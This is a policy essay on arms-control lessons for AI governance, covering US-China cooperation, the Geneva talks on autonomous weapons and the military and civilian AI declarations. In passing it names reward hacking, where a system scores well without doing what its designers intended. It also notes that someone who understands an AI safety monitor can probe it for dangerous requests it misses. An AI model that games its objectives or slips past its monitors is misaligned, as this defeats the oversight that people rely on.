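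In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz ask AI researchers to take up a similar role. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which also took part in the safeguards work with China. They argue that diplomats cannot negotiate sensible limits on military AI until researchers have defined the dangers and found ways to detect them. They also worry about what happens after an accident. Governments usually settle misunderstandings by presenting evidence, but if an AI system causes an attack, its own operators may be unable to explain why or promise that it will not happen again.

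Fujimoto and Benz want the new community to include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as scientists. They suggest that AI models could also take part, though a government would have to trust a model that its rival might have built. They concede that arms control may not work for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, which they attribute to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of the same technology. All three problems also apply to civilian AI.

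The personal connections needed for such a community partly exist. Bucknall and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-authors. Unofficial meetings can also continue when relations between governments are bad. Simon Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a US-China dialogue on nuclear security that experts have held several times since 2018, and which continued when official channels were down.

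Unlike Adler's experts, many leading AI researchers work for competing companies and can share only what their employers allow. The government was the main customer for research on nuclear strategy, and there was no consumer market for nuclear weapons.

### What rivals could share about AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used PALs as a precedent when it proposed cooperation on military AI. It suggested that the United States, China and Russia begin by agreeing on definitions. Unofficial experts would then discuss technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. If those talks went well, the three countries could develop common testing standards and perhaps share failsafe mechanisms or "supervisory algorithms", which monitor other systems. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*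 (Gupta, 2020) lists other ideas from CSET's full report, including translating each other's research and reviving the principle of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

Like Horowitz and Scharre, CSET acknowledges that such help could make a rival's military AI more effective, and adds that the rival might deploy it sooner. PALs did not pose this problem to the same degree, because a lock does not increase a warhead's yield. Many AI safety methods, by contrast, change the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the models better at following instructions. A rival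 that learned an improved version of this method could end up with a model that was both safer and more useful, including to its military.

The difference is one of degree, because PALs had some military value too. According to Bellovin, American generals came to accept them because they could deploy locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The United States was still willing to tell the Soviet Union about PALs, presumably because it thought the added safety outweighed any military advantage. That judgement is harder to make about AI, since nobody can be sure in advance how much a new training method will improve a rival's models.

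Bucknall and colleagues ask whether each kind of cooperation could advance AI in general, help one rival catch up with another, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area of cooperation | Could it improve AI capabilities? | Could it expose secrets or allow harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much compute a developer used for training | Usually not, because it confirms claims about a system instead of improving it | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner might hide a backdoor in the checking tool |
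| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and a common definition of an AI incident | Very little, because they mostly record existing knowledge | Little, although countries may promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared testing software or a joint computing cluster | Possibly, because researchers can use the same tools for other purposes | Partners could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
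| Evaluations, such as benchmarks and joint safety tests | Sometimes, because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model | Some tests involve national secrets, and joint tests may give partners access to models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They assess only the risks of cooperation, so a low-risk area may not be the most valuable one. For instance, agreeing on the definition of an incident would reveal almost nothing but would also do little to make a dangerous model safer.

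People who favour cooperation can reply that rivals could share ways of checking models, which should reveal less than sharing methods for improving them. This is a good argument for verification, where both sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn, as members of the Open Skies treaty did by using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing the checking tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Some methods would still reveal too much. For example, hardware that monitors how a developer uses its chips might require detailed knowledge of the chips.

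The argument is weaker for evaluations. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A test for a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content, or with research into what makes a test reliable. An exchange of testing practices, like the one under the 2026 US-China dialogue, need not include the most sensitive techniques.

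The closest AI equivalent of a PAL is probably a separate system that monitors a model and blocks dangerous actions, much like CSET's supervisory algorithms. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could evaluate such systems together without the same risks as testing each other's models. But the US government controlled the technology behind PALs and could decide for itself what to tell Moscow, whereas companies own many of the systems that monitor AI. PALs also had a technical advantage, because someone who understood the lock still could not arm the weapon without the code. An AI monitor may have no such code, and someone who knows how it works can look for dangerous requests that it fails to catch.

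## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as a test for AI governance

The United States could explain its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union without asking anyone else. Limiting a technology is harder because many governments have to agree on the same text. In AI, governments have tried longest to do this for autonomous weapons, through talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Some people who worry about advanced AI have seen these talks as practice for limiting it. If governments could agree on limits for autonomous weapons, they might later agree on limits for more powerful civilian systems.

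### The argument for starting with weapons

The physicist Anthony Aguirre made this argument in 2020 to people who were concerned about AI but doubted that autonomous weapons mattered much. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He thought the weapons were dangerous in themselves, since swarms of cheap armed drones could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. He also thought governments could use them to practise for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

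Aguirre's argument starts from the similarities between autonomous weapons and advanced AI. In both cases, rivals who fear coming second have a reason to neglect safety. He described such races as easy to lose and hard to win, because a country can lose if it falls behind or if the competition leaves everyone in greater danger. Both technologies also involve secrecy, unclear responsibility when a machine does harm, and systems whose behavior operators may be unable to predict. The danger comes from incompetence in early systems, but shifts to competence as they improve.

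Aguirre then argued that a limit on weapons should be easier to reach than a limit on AGI. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons, the public disliked the weapons, and in 2020 few strong interest groups were pushing for them.

If governments agreed to limit autonomous weapons, Aguirre expected the agreement to set a precedent by showing that countries can gain when all of them hold back. Governments would also have built institutions and gained experience of bargaining over AI with military rivals. Bodies that deal with civilian AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier. Aguirre pointed out that they therefore avoid questions of national power, which would dominate a race to build AGI.

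Even without producing a treaty, the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could teach diplomats how AI works. If the talks do produce one, it could set a precedent for AI governance even if its negotiators move on to other work.

### Doubts about the precedent

Kyle Bogosian replied that other subjects are easier to coordinate on. If the aim is practice, a weapon that armies badly want is an odd place to start. Lamberth and Scharre's proposed agreement on autonomous ships, to which few governments would object, follows the same logic. But Aguirre's remark about civilian bodies suggests that governments may learn little about hard subjects from easy ones.

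Other readers doubted that negotiators could draw a useful line. Rules between states that distrust one another have to be simple and difficult to evade, but autonomy comes in degrees. One commenter imagined someone in an office who clicks to approve every target a machine proposes, without understanding the choice. That weapon has a person in the loop but behaves much like one without. The commenter compared the task to banning fake news from social media feeds, which sounds simple but is hard to write as a rule.

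The same commenter worried that a treaty with little effect would use up goodwill governments would later need for AGI. Another thought campaigners who pushed for a bad rule on weapons would lose credibility when they proposed rules for AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill was limited and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Lamberth and Scharre's history of arms control partly supports him, but their examples are agreements that succeeded.

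The private sector is a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter suggested that the first AGI might come from scientific research or profitable services, in which case treaties about warfare seemed the wrong tool. Aguirre conceded that if private companies mainly developed advanced AI and governments played a secondary role, work on weapons would set less of a precedent and civilian bodies would matter more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities.

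By 2026 private companies were building most frontier models, so much of what Aguirre conceded has come true. But governments remain involved because their armed forces use the same models. His argument is weaker than it was in 2020 but still worth testing against the Geneva talks.

### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013, CCW members first agreed on a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

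In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Members agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and wounded soldiers in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also agreed that policy on these weapons should not hamper peaceful uses of the same technology. The principles required little change from any army, which helps explain why every member accepted them. Supporters of a treaty tried to start negotiations at a review conference in December 2021 but failed.

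Two years later, members gave the experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This avoided the main dispute by letting diplomats draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty.

Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over objections. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. The resolutions were not binding. In a third, in 2025, the Assembly welcomed the "ongoing and valuable work" of the CCW experts. The votes showed that the opponents were isolated, but the drafting stayed in the CCW, where they could block it.

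Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end of the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later the total was more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them. By November around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

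The number of countries backing negotiations grew from 42 to about 100 in fourteen months, which looks like the start of what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, although backing negotiations is easier than adopting a norm. This support did not extend to the states with the most advanced weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

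### Deciding what counts as autonomous

The experts spent years trying to define which weapons they were discussing. The definition matters because a single word can bring an army's existing equipment under the rules or leave it out.

Diplomats argued for a decade about the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). A drone that chooses and destroys an empty radar station, for example, selects its own target but kills nobody. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) keeps the word but adds that a weapon still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. The draft also covers weapons whose operators set the target's parameters in advance.

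Delegates also argued over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes this as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. The chair's earlier draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon then has to do three things by itself instead of two. By December, the draft included the word.

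ICRC (2026), an August paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged the experts not to weaken or narrow the definition in their July draft. They reached a final version on 4 September. That evening their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how they understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of". The group had considered, but did not adopt, wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

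In den Bosch also explained the difference between a target that people have chosen and a class of targets. If officers launch a missile at a particular column of tanks, they have chosen the target, even if the missile steers itself. If they send a drone to attack any tank it finds in an area, the drone selects which tanks to hit, so it falls within the definition.

The following week, the United States told a preparatory meeting that such a definition had "long eluded us", according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia, China and India also took part, and all of them welcomed the experts' report. The governments had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, so the commenters who doubted that negotiators could draw a line were too pessimistic about definitions. They were closer to the truth about rules, because the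 governments had not agreed to give up any of these weapons.

Basing rules on what a system can do could be useful for civilian AI. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers depends on what a laser was designed to do, an approach that fails for general-purpose models. A rule based on capability could cover any model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon, whatever its developer intended.

Such a rule would still be harder to apply to models than to weapons. Engineers who build a drone generally know whether it can choose a target. Developers of a large model often discover its abilities only by testing it, and they may miss some. Models also change after release, as developers update them and users adapt them. The CCW experts left a similar problem unsolved. In September, the United States and France both said the group still had to work out when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.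 For frontier models, that question would come up within months of any agreement. Inspectors would also have to check what a system can do, which is difficult even when they only need to know whether a weapon is autonomous.

### How a few states used the consensus rule

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Before the final sessions, In den Bosch said this made even non-binding elements hard to agree on, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The experts' last day of talks that September shows how the rule worked in practice.

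The Washington Post reconstructed that day from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays its main finding that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) gives more detail. The deleted passages would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked users to consider ethics, and had people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries forced the deletions in a closed session, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes.

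Tan writes for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making the United States look bad. But US partners said something similar in public. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. The United States said the group had needed more time on some issues.

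The deletions are a bad sign for civilian AI safety, which also depends on systems that behave predictably and reliably. If the United States would not accept such requirements in a non-binding document about weapons, it may resist them in an agreement about models that its companies sell. But In den Bosch said the final report still requires that users can understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect, which suggests that some of the idea survived in softer language.

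Many supporters of a treaty thought what remained of the report was enough. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report understated the progress made but gave states a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at the review conference on 16–20 November.

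*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed that week. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening opponents had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

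On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text was a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

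The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, and they left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, according to The News International.

Russia had explained its position in September. It considers existing law sufficient, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and wants each state to decide how people should control these weapons. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. The United States was more flexible about process. It wanted several more years of expert work, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons.

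Officials and campaigners disagreed about whether the result was progress. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, said it showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, called it "an empty agreement", so the institute did not think it had got the precedent it had hoped for.

### The pace of diplomacy and the pace of technology

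Experts first met in 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT was released, and the talks have moved slowly since. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group met formally for 30 days in the three years of its last mandate. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, because members had agreed on a shortened format and skipped the general debate.

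A shortage of meeting days cannot be the main cause, though. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, predicted a year before the outcome that treaty negotiations might not start until after 2026, because states still disagreed about definitions and human control. States then agreed on a definition in September 2026 but still did not start negotiations in November. Russia reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and more meetings would not have changed that. Panama, which wants a treaty, doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion and proposed cutting any similar future mandate to at most five days of meetings.

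Delay also made agreement harder, because governments now have programmes to protect. In 2013 fully autonomous weapons were mostly a prospect. By 2026 countries were developing and using them, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts. Tan reports that, after President Trump ordered an update in June, the Pentagon was revising its own rules on autonomous weapons, some of which resembled the passages deleted in Geneva.

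Frontier AI is further along this path than autonomous weapons were when the talks began. Companies earn large revenues from it, and armed forces already use it. Thirteen years of discussion before negotiations would be too long for a technology whose developers release new models several times a year. Even the two years allowed for the next stage of the weapons talks would cover several generations of models.

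An agreement that is slow to negotiate can stay relevant if it does not depend on technical details. In den Bosch said the experts wanted a definition that would "withstand the test of time", and a definition based on capability might do so. For civilian AI, governments could agree on broad duties and let experts update the tests and thresholds, so that a new training method would not require a new treaty. The American idea of technical subgroups resembles this approach. India similarly suggested that members use the forum to compare how they put the agreed elements into practice.

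### Whether to blame the forum

If the consensus rule caused the failure, AI safety agreements should be negotiated in a forum that doesn't require consensus. When CCW talks produced only weak limits on land mines in 1996, Canada and its partners wrote a ban outside the convention within about a year, and another group of states did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will also have to negotiate outside the convention. According to The News International, some former military officials also think states should be prepared to consider this.

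Many governments disagree, including some that want a treaty. South Africa asked in September for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving to another forum would deepen divisions. India, Japan and South Korea stressed that the CCW includes the major military powers. Those powers' participation matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for land mines. A ban on mines could still bring benefits elsewhere if a few large armies kept theirs, but a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most likely to use them.

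The consensus rule also does not fully explain the outcome. CCW members banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, but armies had little use for those weapons, whereas the United States and Russia want freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Moving the talks to a forum where they had no veto would not have changed their reasons for opposing limits. On this point, the Geneva talks are evidence against norms transferring from military AI to advanced AI, because advanced AI is at least as valuable to the governments that would have to accept limits.

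The choice of forum matters more when the state blocking an agreement is not essential to it. Russia resisted the final text longest, and every state in the CCW has a veto. But Russia is not a leading developer of frontier models, so an agreement on their safety could begin without it. Such an agreement would need China, which told the September meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate everyone could accept, though it did not ask for a binding treaty. The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 needed the consent of only two governments, and states that dislike the voluntary declarations on military AI can decline to join without blocking them.

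A treaty among willing states might work better for civilian AI than for weapons in one respect, because a company outside the treaty may want to sell to customers inside it, while an army outside has no reason to follow its rules. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Market access gives signatories some influence over companies in countries that refuse to sign, but none over models that a company keeps for its own use or supplies only to its own government.

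Aguirre hoped the talks would provide both a precedent and experience, and the experience has held up better. Diplomats from rival powers now have shared terms for discussing what a machine can do, and In den Bosch said the group's value went well beyond its report. How much of that experience can carry over to civilian AI depends on who has it. In den Bosch thanked governments, the UN, the Red Cross, campaigners and academics for their work. He did not mention companies, which would be the ones who know what the systems can do in talks on frontier models. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

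## The military AI declarations and the civilian AI safety summits

Voluntary declarations avoid the veto that held up the talks in Geneva. Since 2023 governments have produced two sets of these non-binding declarations, one on military AI and one on civilian AI, and many governments have signed both. If norms pass easily from military to civilian AI, these texts should contain some sign of it.

### Declarations on military AI

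The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, on the last day of a summit in The Hague, and published a revised version that November. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not among the early supporters. By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

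The final version has ten measures. According to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, armed forces should be able to audit their AI systems, give each one an explicit and well-defined use, and test it rigorously throughout its life. Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and senior officials should review the uses with the most serious consequences. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces the February version, under which states should also be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

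*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute, explains that governments endorsing the declaration have to make sure their armed forces adopt its principles. That duty covers only military organisations. *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (Rosen, 2024) points out that an intelligence agency such as the CIA could use AI to identify targets without any obligation to follow the declaration.

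In March 2024 the US State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025. The declaration had 54 endorsers, a little over a quarter of the UN's members, so it lost its main promoter before reaching the tipping point for a new norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at about a third of states.

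The other military effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a short "Call to Action", and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a 20-point "Blueprint for Action". REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* gives the summits' central idea, that armed forces should use AI responsibly and lawfully throughout its life cycle. Just Security found that it offered little on how to do so.

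The organisers of the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, tried to fill that gap. Under the resulting "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026), states would train operators before they use a system, consider its legal and humanitarian risks before deployment, keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents. They would also appoint an official responsible for the subject. States would exchange methods of legal review, hold joint table-top exercises and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

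An expert commission that grew out of the first summit made five core recommendations, only two of which appear in the A Coruña text, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). States left out the proposals for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. Kenya is to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026).

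### Declarations on civilian AI

Britain started the civilian AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly out of concern about frontier models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are internal rules for finding and reducing severe risks.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how France, working with India, broadened the Paris meeting of February 2025 into an "AI Action Summit" about access, jobs and sustainability as well as safety. The organisers did not invite Yoshua Bengio, who had led an international scientific report on AI safety, to present it in the official programme. The changes disappointed people worried about advanced AI, while others were pleased to discuss energy use and biased models instead. The New Delhi summit of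 February 2026 kept the broader agenda.

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together. This joint testing is more practical than anything the summit declarations require. China is not a member of the network.

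The table compares support for the declarations from both series. The figures for the 2024 civilian summit in Seoul refer to the ministers' statement, because a separate leaders' declaration had fewer signatories.

| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military: The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Military: Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 countries by March 2024 | Yes | No |
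| Military: Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| Military: A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries on the day, 45 later | No | No |
| Civilian: Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian: Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Civilian: Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes |
| Civilian: New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes |

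Support for the civilian declarations has grown, while support for the military ones peaked in 2024. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text, then both endorsed the New Delhi declaration just over two weeks later, as Fortune (2026) reported. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The A Coruña text was more specific and also dealt with military AI, and either difference could have deterred the two governments. Their choices therefore don't establish that they will cooperate on civilian AI but not on military AI.

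### Why support fell at A Coruña

Fewer countries endorsed the A Coruña declaration than the Seoul text, but low attendance was not the cause. Governments from 85 countries went to A Coruña. About 91 had gone to Seoul, where 61 endorsed the text and 30 did not, according to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*. Slow approval in national capitals explains a little of the drop. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, counted 35 signatories on the last day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. That is still only about half as many countries as attended, compared with two-thirds in Seoul.

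American documents from the previous autumn show how far US policy had changed. In October 2025, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* rejected "all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The United States then voted against a UN resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day discussion, but the US *Explanation of vote* warned that it could lead to central control over a critical technology and over "the United States of America's warfighters".

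These statements do not fully explain the American position at A Coruña, because the diplomats also said they welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN, and the REAIM summits are outside it. But the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the UN resolution, and the A Coruña text takes note of that resolution. American officials may therefore have seen the summit as part of the UN effort they opposed.

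The A Coruña text also conflicted with newer American policy. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy replaced most talk of responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism" and permitted "any lawful use" of AI. A state that follows the A Coruña text would do more than the law requires, such as certifying systems for particular uses.

China's refusal to sign is harder to explain, because much of what its diplomats said agrees with the declaration. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, from Geopolitechs, translates a foreign ministry readout in which the head of the Chinese delegation said weapons should always remain under human control and armies should obey humanitarian law. The readout includes no reason for refusing to sign. A Beijing Daily reporter suggested, unofficially, that China found the principles vague and feared they would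 preserve a Western lead.

China's main objection to the Seoul text was to its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, and China still did not sign, so it must have had another reason. It may prefer the UN, where it has more support and every state takes part. The readout endorsed a UN role, and Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) recounts that Shen repeated the point at the UN's discussions that June. China was not among the states that opposed the UN resolution or abstained on it. If both governments meant what they said, the United States thought the summits were too close to the UN, while China wanted them closer.

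Other countries had different reasons to hesitate. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. That discomfort is a little surprising, since under the agreed wording states need only "consider" many of the steps or take them "where appropriate". RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum.

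India is not on the Spanish list, possibly because the A Coruña text calls on states to uphold both human rights law and humanitarian law, as applicable. India (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. However, that statement was about the UN resolution, which India voted for anyway.

### The legal wall between the two fields

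Laws and treaties also separate military from civilian AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a model to both hospitals and armies, the Act still covers the civilian use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty, excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue are also confined to the "non-military domain".

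Governments had several reasons for wanting these exclusions. Csernatoni (2024) writes in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* that EU members insisted on their sovereign right to ensure their own security and wanted to protect their most advanced defence technology. Defence is also largely outside the EU's powers. The Council of Europe's treaty raises a further problem because soldiers may lawfully do things in war that human rights law would forbid in peacetime. India similarly objected that human rights law was not a subject for the UN's disarmament committee. The exclusions made the civilian agreements easier to finish.

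Because of these exclusions, no civilian body assesses the whole risk from a model used by both armies and the public. The UN's 40 scientists can report on how reliably such a model performs in a hospital but not in a command centre. If an army discovers a serious flaw, none of these agreements requires it to tell civilian regulators. The civilian rules do cover some dangers related to weapons. For instance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models directs developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of a model and the risk that it could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

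Civilian and military AI governance can still influence each other indirectly. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* calls the military exclusions in civilian AI rules "porous" because those rules affect which products are on the market, how courts interpret the law and what it costs to build AI. A developer that redesigns a model to satisfy European regulators will probably sell much the same model to armies. Military work has less influence on civilian AI, since armies have little reason to publish what they learn about the models they buy.

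Funding moves between civilian and military AI more easily than oversight does. In October 2025 the European Commission made defence one of eleven flagship sectors in its strategy for expanding AI use. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's usual separation of military and civilian AI. The strategy promotes military use of AI without extending the AI Act's safeguards to it.

### What civilian governance could borrow from armies

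*The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI* (Conn, 2025) makes the main case for including armed forces in general discussions of AI. Conn argues that discussions without armies leave out the deadliest uses. She adds that many military uses, such as payroll and navigation, are quite ordinary, and that armies want advice from civilian engineers. Her most important claim is that armies are among the most cautious organisations when they adopt new technology, because a failure can kill their own people, so their standards could raise those of consumer products.

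Conn recommends two military practices in particular for civilian AI. Under Human Readiness Levels, which the Pentagon recently adopted, a system can't move to its next stage of development until its designers have properly accounted for the people who will use it. A framework from the engineering association IEEE sets out ethical and technical problems at each stage of a defence system's life, and Conn says nine of its ten categories apply directly to civilian AI. She led both projects, so she has an interest in their success, and she presents their use in civilian AI as a proposal.

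Armies may not be as careful as this argument requires. Conn accepts that they may rush out untested weapons in wartime. Civilian developers do much of the testing of the commercial chatbots on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal.

Testing systems for defined uses would be the most useful military practice to borrow. Under the A Coruña text, armies should test each system this way and, where appropriate, certify it for those uses. This is practical for an army, which knows what it wants a system to do and can refuse to buy one that fails. The developer of a public chatbot cannot list everything that people will ask it to do. However, a hospital that wants the chatbot to summarise patients' records could test it for that task and forbid other uses. The military practice therefore suits organisations that adopt AI better than it suits developers of frontier models. The civilian institutes' tests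 of dangerous abilities are a closer fit for frontier models.

Clear responsibility could also carry over to civilian AI. In an army, a chain of command identifies who approved an operation, and the A Coruña text adds records and reviews so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. An AI company could name an executive who must approve each release. An officer who ignores this responsibility may face military discipline, but an executive would be answerable only under domestic law.

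Legal review looks harder to adapt to civilian AI. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare comply with international law. Rosen notes that this duty does not necessarily cover programs that only advise commanders, so armies may not apply it to much of their AI. Military reviewers can judge a weapon against established law, but international law has no comparable rules about how safe a civilian frontier model must be, so someone would have to write that standard first.

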